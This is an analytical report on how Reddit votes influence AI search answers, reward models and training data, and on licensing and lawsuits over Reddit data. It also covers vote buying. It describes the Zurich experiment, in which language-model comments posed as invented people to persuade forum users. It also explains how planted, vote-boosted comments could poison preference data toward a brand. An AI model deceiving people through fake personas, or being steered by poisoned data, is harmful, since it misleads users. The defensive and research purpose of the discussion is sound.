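Voters' preferences can also affect a chatbot's answers without any training on votes. Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, finds posts and comments on the site and combines them into a single answer. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited the feature with 10,000 questions based on posts from 20 advice and support subreddits. They submitted each question three times, then collected the threads the feature had used, which contained 14.68 million comments.

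Repeating the questions mattered because the system often used different sources each time. Two runs of the same question used exactly the same posts only 41.8% of the time for large subreddits and 24.6% for small ones. When the posts were the same, the answers were usually almost identical, so most of the variation came from the search rather than the writing.

The researchers compared comments within the same thread to find out which ones the system favours. The comments it used had a median score percentile of 0.91, against 0.45 for the rest. An increase of one standard deviation in a comment's score percentile multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88, which would raise a 5% chance to about 13%. The comments it used had also appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, against 5.9 hours for the rest, so the advantage of early comments carries over into the answers.

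The researchers also compared the kinds of language associated with higher scores and with selection:

| Feature of the comment | Association with votes | Odds ratio for selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal writing | Positive | 1.49 |
| Personal experience | Negative | 0.79 |
| Positive emotion | Negative | 0.80 |
| Negative emotion | Slightly positive | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Toxicity | Slightly positive | 0.99 (not significant) |

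The system mostly favoured the same kinds of writing as voters, but it did not just copy the votes. After the researchers adjusted for a comment's score, level in the thread and timing, personal experience still lowered its odds of selection (0.86), and formal writing still raised them (1.21). At equal visibility, toxicity slightly lowered the odds (0.95), although voters had slightly rewarded it.

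The negative association between votes and personal experience seems to conflict with VASTU, where words such as "I" and "my" predicted approval in advice subreddits. The results may differ because the audit included replies at every level of a thread. People who asked for advice often reply to thank someone or add details about themselves, and such replies may get few votes. The audit's measure of personal experience also included past-tense verbs and words for feelings and perceptions.

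The writing step then removed most of the remaining personal voice. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers. They made up 0.3% of GPT-4o-mini's words and 0.9% of GPT-5's when those systems answered the same questions after a web search. Those two systems almost never cited Reddit, so AI-written answers probably lack personal voice in general, though the loss was strongest in Reddit Answers.

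All of this concerns retrieval, the choice of text that a system looks up while it answers, so the audit does not show that votes changed what any model learned in training. It also can't show that high scores cause comments to be selected, because comments that answer the question well may both score higher and suit the system better. A test of training should turn off search. Otherwise a chatbot may appear to have learned voters' preferences when it is only repeating highly upvoted comments that it found through search.

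### A test for pretraining

To test a score threshold, a builder can continue training several copies of one base model, each on the same number of tokens of Reddit text. One copy gets text chosen regardless of score, and the others get text with minimum scores of, say, 3, 10 and 100. The sets should have the same mix of subreddits, months and text lengths, and for comments the same mix of delays after the original post. Otherwise, a higher threshold would also favor larger subreddits and earlier comments. Training each version at least three times, with different random samples, shows how much the results vary by chance.

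The builder then gives every model the same questions, with search turned off, and counts jokes, contradictions and other habits in the answers. Suppose one model jokes in 4% of its answers and another in 6%. With 500 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. Collecting 2,000 answers from each reduces the standard error to 0.7 points, and the 2-point gap is then almost three times the standard error.

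If the models joke more often as the vote threshold rises, filtering by votes is the likely cause. If all the Reddit-trained models joke equally often, and more than the base model, the cause is probably Reddit text in general.

Humour is hard to measure. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a study of upvotes on stories and jokes, reports a hand check of its automatic detectors. The pun detector flagged jokes that were not puns and missed some that were. A detector for techniques that regular readers would consider low-effort or overused flagged 99% of jokes. A chatbot can do the labelling instead, but its labels need checking too. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices between answers matched the majority choices of human judges 69.8% of the time. People who don't know which model wrote each answer should therefore label at least a few hundred answers.

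The toolkit in *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures aspects of tone, such as politeness and concision, in preference data and models. In the paper's analysis, votes from a general chatbot comparison site did not favour polite answers, while two other preference datasets did. Preferences depend on who is judging and what they are asking about, so the people whose preferences are used for comparison should resemble the chatbot's intended users.

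### A test for reward models

A reward model is cheaper to test because it only has to score existing text. Take 500 questions with one good answer each, and make these changes separately:

- Add a joke that doesn't affect the information. Since a joke also makes the answer longer, compare it with a version that has a plain sentence of the same length.
- Open with a contradiction, such as "Contrary to what most people think", and leave the rest unchanged. Use questions where most people are right, so that the contradiction is a mistake.
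- Make the answer 50% longer by repeating its points in other words.

Using the same joke in every answer would only test that joke, so the wording should vary. People should also judge a sample of the pairs, because a preference is only a fault if the intended users don't share it.

Suppose the reward model prefers the joke in 310 of the 500 pairs, or 62%. The standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) = 0.022

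and the 95% interval is 62% plus or minus 1.96 × 2.2 percentage points, or about 58% to 66%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the preference. But the reward model may have inherited it from the language model that its developers started with.

To find out whether the votes are responsible, a builder needs a second reward model trained on the same pairs with labels from another source. Paid judges could relabel a few thousand pairs, seeing the comments in random order and without scores. Both reward models should start from the same language model and train on only the relabeled pairs, one with the votes as labels and the other with the judges' choices.

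Suppose the second model prefers the joke in 275 of the 500 test pairs, or 55%. Both models scored the same pairs, so the difference between them depends only on the pairs where they disagree. If only the vote-trained model chose the joke in 65 pairs and only the other model chose it in 30, the difference is 35 pairs, or 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 11. This would be good evidence that the vote-based labels increased the preference for jokes. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test questions, so the builder should also retrain both models with different random seeds.

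Finally, the test should include subreddits absent from training. A model trained on cooking and engineering questions may have learned to favor jokes about cooking or jokes in any answer. Testing it on legal questions can distinguish the two. A general preference would be the more serious problem for a chatbot that answers questions on every subject. Each new subreddit needs several hundred pairs. With only 50, a result of 62% would have an interval of about 49% to 75%, which is too wide to rule out no preference.

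## Obtaining Reddit data in 2026: licences, lawsuits and vote manipulation

Stanford researchers built SHP by scraping Reddit without any agreement with the company. Repeating that work is now much harder because Reddit has restricted its data, sold access to Google and OpenAI, and sued several companies that took posts without paying. Recent scores may also be less useful than old ones, because marketers have more reason to buy votes and machines write some of the comments.

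### From free archives to paid access

Until 2023, many researchers got their Reddit data from Pushshift, a project that Jason Baumgartner started in 2015. Pushshift copied posts and comments through Reddit's API, the interface through which programs request data, and published them as monthly files. OpenWebText2's links and scores came from these files.

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its API. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, told The New York Times that Reddit didn't need to give its data to the world's largest companies for free. In May Reddit cut off Pushshift for breaking its terms, and later let the project serve only approved moderators. From July, large users of the API had to pay $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Some popular apps closed, and thousands of subreddits went private in protest. According to Data Phoenix, the blackouts also affected people's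 experience of Google search.

The need for permission, more than the price of requests, made the data so hard to get. Since 2023, Reddit's API terms have barred people from training a model on users' content without the permission of whoever holds the rights. Paying for requests therefore lets an app display comments, but a dataset builder can't assume it also gives them the right to train on those comments. One request can return 100 items, so fetching the 17 billion posts and comments that existed at the end of 2023 would take 170 million requests and cost only about $41,000. At the free limit of 100 requests a minute, the same job would take just over three years.

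Copies of the old Pushshift files still circulate through file-sharing networks, and volunteers have continued the collection. Many academic projects depend on these files. They can include comments that users later deleted, and having a copy doesn't settle whether someone may train on it or publish a dataset from it.

According to Tom's Guide's *Google strikes $60m deal with Reddit for AI training data*, Reddit spent the second half of 2023 considering whether to block Google and Bing from indexing its posts, because AI companies were using them without paying, but it chose to sell licences instead.

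### What Google and OpenAI pay for

In January 2024 Reddit signed data licensing agreements worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million from them in 2024, according to the listing documents that Fortune (2024) summarized. Google's licence, announced in February, is reportedly worth about $60 million a year. If the $203 million includes that licence, Google accounts for most of the total.

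OpenAI's licence followed in May 2024. Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Stock Plunges After Hours On S&P 500 Exclusion* gives an estimate of $70 million a year for it and puts combined revenue from the two licences at about $140 million in 2025, or 6% of Reddit's total. The annual prices come from press reports and estimates, so they are less certain than the figures in Reddit's filing.

Both companies receive the data through Reddit's Data API, but public descriptions of it are vague. Reddit wrote that Google would get "public posts, comments, etc." Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* adds that the company will receive "enhanced signals" to help it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit content. OpenAI (2024) describes "real-time, structured, and unique content" that will help its tools understand and show Reddit discussions. Its announcement doesn't mention training, although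 press reports usually describe the agreement as a training licence.

None of these announcements mentions scores, upvote ratios or timestamps. The ordinary API has long returned all three for posts, and scores and timestamps for comments, so the licensed version probably does too. That is an inference:

| Item | What the companies have announced | What seems likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of posts and comments | Included | |
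| Posting times | Delivery in real time | Included |
| Scores | Nothing | Included |
| Upvote ratios | Nothing | Included for posts, unclear for comments |
| Number of views | Nothing | Unclear |
| Use of votes in training | Nothing | Unclear |

Of the data that "enhanced signals" might include, each comment's view count would matter most, because Google could divide votes by views and remove much of the early-comment advantage without discarding any pairs. But the phrase could equally mean a post's topic or whether moderators removed the post.

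Even with access to the scores, Google and OpenAI might not use them for training. They could use votes only to decide which threads to show in search results, or ignore them. Neither company has to disclose how it uses them. OpenAI's choice of links for WebText is good evidence of its methods in 2019, but not of how it trains models now.

### Renewal talks

Both licences were due for renewal in 2026. In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit's executives had discussed whether renewing Google's was still in the company's interest. IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping* attributes the concern to Google's AI features, which now answer many questions within the search page and so give people less reason to click through to Reddit and see its advertising. The data Reddit licenses to Google may therefore be helping to reduce Reddit's own traffic.

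On 29 October Huffman told investors that Reddit was in "active discussions" with Google and that any deal had to be "a fair exchange of value", according to Engadget's *Reddit will force users to log in as AI is killing search*. He gave no details. At the end of November, Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit Continues To Decline* (2026) still treated renewal as an open question.

Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. The investor article *Reddit Aktie* reports revenue of $895 million for the third quarter of 2026, including $847 million from advertising. The remaining $48 million includes licensing and other income, so licences brought in at most 5.4% of the total. Reddit could afford to lose a licence, but it would miss a possible increase in licensing income. Analysts at the bank Wells Fargo had forecast that the two renewals could bring in $550 million a year, compared with about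 $130 million, according to Asianet Newsable. The analysts also thought the licences had slowed Reddit's user growth.

If its Reddit licence ended, Google would presumably lose the licensed feed but not necessarily the posts. Google said in 2024 that the agreement did not change its use of publicly crawlable pages, including for training. According to AdExchanger, Huffman complained in October that Google was still crawling Reddit "as hard as ever". A public page shows a comment's text and usually its score, but revisiting billions of pages to keep the scores current is much less efficient than receiving a feed.

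### The login-only plan

Reddit also plans to put most of its site behind a login, starting with tests outside the United States. Huffman's reasons include better advertising and less scraping. Engadget describes a site where people without an account can't view content, but *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the homepage and pages reached through search engines or shared links will stay open. The two reports probably differ because Reddit hasn't decided which pages will require a login.

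According to Fischer, Reddit says that most unauthorized scraping happens on pages anyone can see without logging in. Requiring a login for those pages would stop the simplest scrapers. It would also weaken the common defence that a scraper read a public page without agreeing to anything, because someone who scrapes from an account has explicitly accepted Reddit's user agreement.

The plan could also change the scores. Only people with accounts can vote, so logged-out visitors from search engines have added to a post's views but not to its votes. Suppose 1,000 people see a post, half of them are logged in, and 4% of the logged-in users upvote it, giving it 20 upvotes. If login becomes compulsory and half of the other visitors open accounts, 750 people see the post. At the same 4%, it gets 30 upvotes from a smaller audience. A builder who uses the same minimum score for posts from before and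 after the change would then be applying two different standards.

### The lawsuits over scraping

Reddit sued Anthropic in California state court in 2025, alleging that the company's bots had scraped its site to train the chatbot Claude. The claims are breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass on Reddit's servers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright.

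In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to state court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains the test she applied. Federal copyright law overrides a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to copyright. The judge found that Reddit's content probably meets the first condition, but that its claims don't meet the second, because each depends on something more than copying, such as breaking the conditions for access or putting a load on Reddit's servers.

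AI companies have relied on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, to defend themselves against authors and publishers. Fair use is a defence to copyright claims, so if Reddit can show that a scraper agreed to its terms and broke them, the scraper will need another defence.

The order decides only where the case will be heard. Judge Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but she was relying on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer accepted that the agreement lets bots onto the site but bars scraping, while describing Reddit's contract theory as only "an allegation of a bargain". The state court still has to decide whether a company can enter a contract by sending a bot to a website.

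Reddit's other suit, in New York, is against the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping firms: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleges that the scraping firms bypassed a Google system called SearchGuard to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity used those posts. The suit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work.

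SerpApi asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in most of what users write and that the barrier belonged to Google (Weld, 2026, *Web Scraper Seeks Toss Of Reddit Copyright Claims*). On 31 July Judge Paul Engelmayer largely refused (Weld, 2026, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*).

News reports differ on which claims survived. Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire* reports that a civil conspiracy claim survived and that the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims were dismissed. Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Stock Set For Worst Day On Record* (2026) reports that the DMCA claims can proceed. The two accounts are consistent if the alleged conspiracy was to violate the DMCA. The case was still ongoing in November, when Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping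 Suit* covered a dispute over Perplexity's choice of law firm.

SerpApi had won an early ruling in a similar suit brought by Google. Punto Informatico reports that Judge Engelmayer distinguished the two cases because Google had referred only in general terms to its licences to display copyrighted material, whereas Reddit alleged that its licence with Google expressly forbids some uses of the data. Reddit's licence is therefore part of its case against companies that never signed it. If the licence lapses, Reddit may find it harder to make the same argument about posts scraped from Google afterwards.

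### What the suits mean for existing datasets

Neither suit concerns a published research dataset, so the legal risk for such datasets is uncertain. It probably depends on how much of Reddit a dataset contains and how its builders collected the data.

Reddit supplied only links and scores for OpenWebText. US copyright law doesn't protect bare facts, and the number of votes on a link is probably one. Newspapers and other publishers have a more obvious interest than Reddit in the text of the linked pages. A quality classifier is even further removed from Reddit's content, because its weights don't contain readable comments.

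SHP carries more legal risk because it reproduces what users wrote. Someone who downloads it from Hugging Face doesn't access Reddit's servers, so claims like those against Anthropic fit that person less well than whoever did the scraping. The DMCA claim also seems a poor fit for data that researchers collected through an open API, because they bypassed no barrier. But users still own their comments, and a dataset's publisher can't grant rights it never had. A company that plans to sell a model trained on SHP should get legal advice first. Scraping Reddit anew in 2026 is much riskier, because Reddit's terms and its willingness to sue are now well known.

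### Objections from users and researchers

Many users object that Reddit sells work they did for free. 404 Media read the company's listing documents as confirmation that Reddit had spent the previous year tightening control over the site and making money from users' data. The complaint applies to voters too, because Google's engineers would have little use for scores if millions of people hadn't spent time choosing between comments. In announcing the deals, the companies offered those people new features but no share of the money.

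Reddit answers that it protects its users from companies that would take their posts anyway. After the July ruling, a spokesperson said that Reddit supports responsible access to public content but opposes companies that bypass its protections and profit without permission. Perplexity replied that Reddit was trying to control public web pages that it doesn't own. Both have a point, since users hold the copyright in their posts, as SerpApi argued, but Reddit pays for the site and can set conditions for using it. The New York case may decide whether those conditions bind someone who reads a copy elsewhere, which is a large part of the dispute.

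The loss of Pushshift made it harder for researchers to repeat published work. A study of early comments or herding needs the scores of ordinary threads, often recorded at several times. In its joint announcement with OpenAI, Reddit wrote that its content must be accessible to people who study community and belonging online. That is much narrower than letting anyone download the entire archive, and it leaves Reddit to decide which research qualifies. Reddit might be less willing to provide data for a study of whether its votes are easy to manipulate than for one about belonging.

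### Buying votes and planting comments

People tried to cheat Reddit's voting long before chatbots, which is why Reddit began fuzzing its vote counts. AI products have increased the reward for cheating. Google notes that people look to Reddit for product recommendations and travel advice. A hotel that gets a favourable comment to the top of a thread may now reach readers of that thread, people who search Google, and people who ask a chatbot where to stay. Reddit Answers strongly favours comments with high scores, so bought votes could also get a comment into its answers.

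A few well-timed votes can move a new post up the page, where genuine readers see it and add their own. Glenski and Weninger's experiment with added upvotes shows that early votes matter, but it didn't measure how many people buy them. Votes are anonymous, so outsiders can't count the bought ones directly.

The number needed to mislead a dataset depends on its rules:

| Rule | Starting point | Bought upvotes needed |
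| --- | --- | --- |
| WebText: link with a score of at least 3 | Score of 1 | 2 |
| DataComp-LM: ELI5 comment with a score of at least 5, highest in its thread | Score of 1, best rival 15 | 15 |
| SHP: later comment with a higher score | Score of 3, rival 15 | 13 |
| SHP with a score ratio of at least 2 | Score of 3, rival 15 | 27 |
| SHP with a score ratio of at least 2 | Score of 3, rival 450 | 897 |

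These figures apply only if nobody else votes and Reddit doesn't remove the bought votes. They show why a minimum ratio gives little protection in quiet threads.

The later-comment rule may even make the problem worse. Marketers often look for an existing thread that ranks well in search, add a comment about a product, and buy votes for it. The planted comment arrives late and outscores earlier answers, which counts as evidence of quality under the rule. In a thread with 20 comments, a planted comment that comes last and scores highest produces 19 pairs, all with the advertisement labelled as the better answer. Stanford's suggested limit of five pairs per post would reduce the damage considerably.

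Paid votes are a systematic error because they consistently favour whoever pays. A few hundred pairs distorted by paid votes would hardly affect a reward model's overall accuracy on SHP, but they could train it to score one brand of mattress too highly, especially if the dataset has little else about mattresses.

### Machine-written comments

A growing share of Reddit's content was posted after chatbots arrived. Reddit had about 17 billion posts and comments at the end of 2023, and Fischer reports more than 27 billion by the third quarter of 2026. If Reddit counted them the same way both times, about 37% of them are less than three years old.

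Estimates of how much Reddit text is AI-generated depend on detectors that make mistakes. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun et al., 2024) used a detector to estimate that the AI-generated share of Reddit text rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in October 2024, while the shares on Medium and Quora rose to well over a third. ChatGPT didn't exist in January 2022, so most of the 1.31% was probably human writing that the detector misclassified.

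If the detector wrongly flags 1.31% of human text and catches 60% of machine-written text, a flagged share of 2.45% means that about 1.9% of the text is machine-written. Deleting everything flagged would then remove slightly more human text than machine-written text. The machine-written share has probably risen since 2024, and chatbot drafts that people have edited are harder to detect.

Votes may not remove this text either. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted comments written by language models on r/changemyview to test whether a model could persuade people in a real discussion. Users of the forum present an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Some of the researchers' comments were written as if by invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault and a Black man who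 opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the original poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

The subreddit's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments and received thousands of upvotes and over 100 deltas. The researchers defended the work as a way to learn about a serious risk and said they had checked each comment before posting. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the subreddit's rules banned undisclosed AI. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university issued a warning, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

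The researchers reported that the comments were several times as persuasive as those of ordinary users, but they never published a full paper for others to check. Readers upvoted invented personal histories because they couldn't check them, so a dataset builder can't treat a high score as proof that a person wrote the comment or that the experience in it happened.

r/changemyview is one of the 18 subreddits in SHP. The experiment didn't affect SHP, whose posts all date from before 2023, but a new dataset built from the same subreddit could include the comments if its source copied them before their removal.

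### Whether recent votes are as good as old ones

Changes to Reddit itself may be as good a reason to distrust recent scores as the more obvious problems of bought votes and chatbots. Everyone in a subreddit used to see roughly the same list, so votes came from whoever happened to be reading. Reddit now personalizes feeds for logged-in users, and the login-only plan would give it more readers to personalize for. Showing a post mainly to people who will probably like it raises its net approval without making the post any better. For example, if 5% of a subreddit's members would upvote a post, but 10% of the people Reddit picks for it would, the post gets 100 upvotes from 1,000 viewers instead of 50.

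This is mainly a problem for methods that compare different posts, such as a minimum score for links. It should affect preference pairs less, because two comments in the same thread have a similar audience. Reddit's machine translation could affect both. AdExchanger reports that Reddit has used it to attract readers in other countries. If those readers can vote, some of a comment's upvotes will come from people who read a translation, which may be better or worse than the original.

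Most of the known changes suggest that recent votes are worse, but this isn't certain because nobody seems to have measured how well scores match quality in 2026 with a method like Stoddard's. For cooking, history or basic science, where a good answer from 2019 is usually still good, the older data are safer. For questions about current software, prices or laws, a builder needs recent threads and should plan to spend more on checking them.

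### Checks for a builder

A cut-off of 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, excludes nearly all chatbot-written text. Builders should apply it to each comment, because someone may have replied to a 2019 thread in 2025. The date on which the source collected each score also matters. Votes can keep arriving for years, so a 2019 comment's score from 2026 may include recently bought votes. Some archives collected scores too early, saving comments within seconds of posting, before anybody could vote. A file in which nearly every comment has a score of 1 is useless for preference pairs.

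Planted comments often come from new accounts, so it is worth comparing the scores of comments from accounts less than 90 days old with the rest. Deleting everything from new accounts would remove many of the most useful threads, because people often open an account to ask an embarrassing medical or legal question. A dataset builder could keep those questions by applying the 90-day limit only to answers. Neither the comparison nor the limit detects bought votes, and people can get around the limit by buying old accounts. An account opened at the start of a four-month campaign like the one in Zurich would also pass the limit before the campaign ended.

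**Fragile labels.** One way to find labels that bought votes could have changed is to subtract 20 points from the preferred comment in each pair and check whether it still wins. A win of 60 to 45 fails this test, while a win of 600 to 45 passes. If most of the pairs about consumer products fail, a small purchase of votes could have decided their labels. It is sensible to check pairs that mention a brand or contain a link separately, because marketers have more reason to buy votes for those than for a science explanation. When the source allows it, collecting scores twice, a week or more apart, can also help, since a large fall may mean that Reddit removed suspicious votes.

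Each example should keep the identifiers of its post and comments, the subreddit name, the posting times, and the name of its source file. With these, someone can later remove a comment that its author deleted, or every comment from an account that turns out to be fake. If the dataset contains only text and labels, its builder has to match the text by hand to do either.

Reddit's terms have changed several times, so builders should save the version that applied on the day of collection rather than just link to the current one. They should also keep any written approval and record whether they used the API, a licensed feed or somebody else's archive. A licence should state whether the buyer can train on votes, publish examples, and keep both the data and the trained models after it expires. The last point matters, as Google and OpenAI's renewals show, because a dataset that takes two years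 to build and test can easily outlast a two-year licence.
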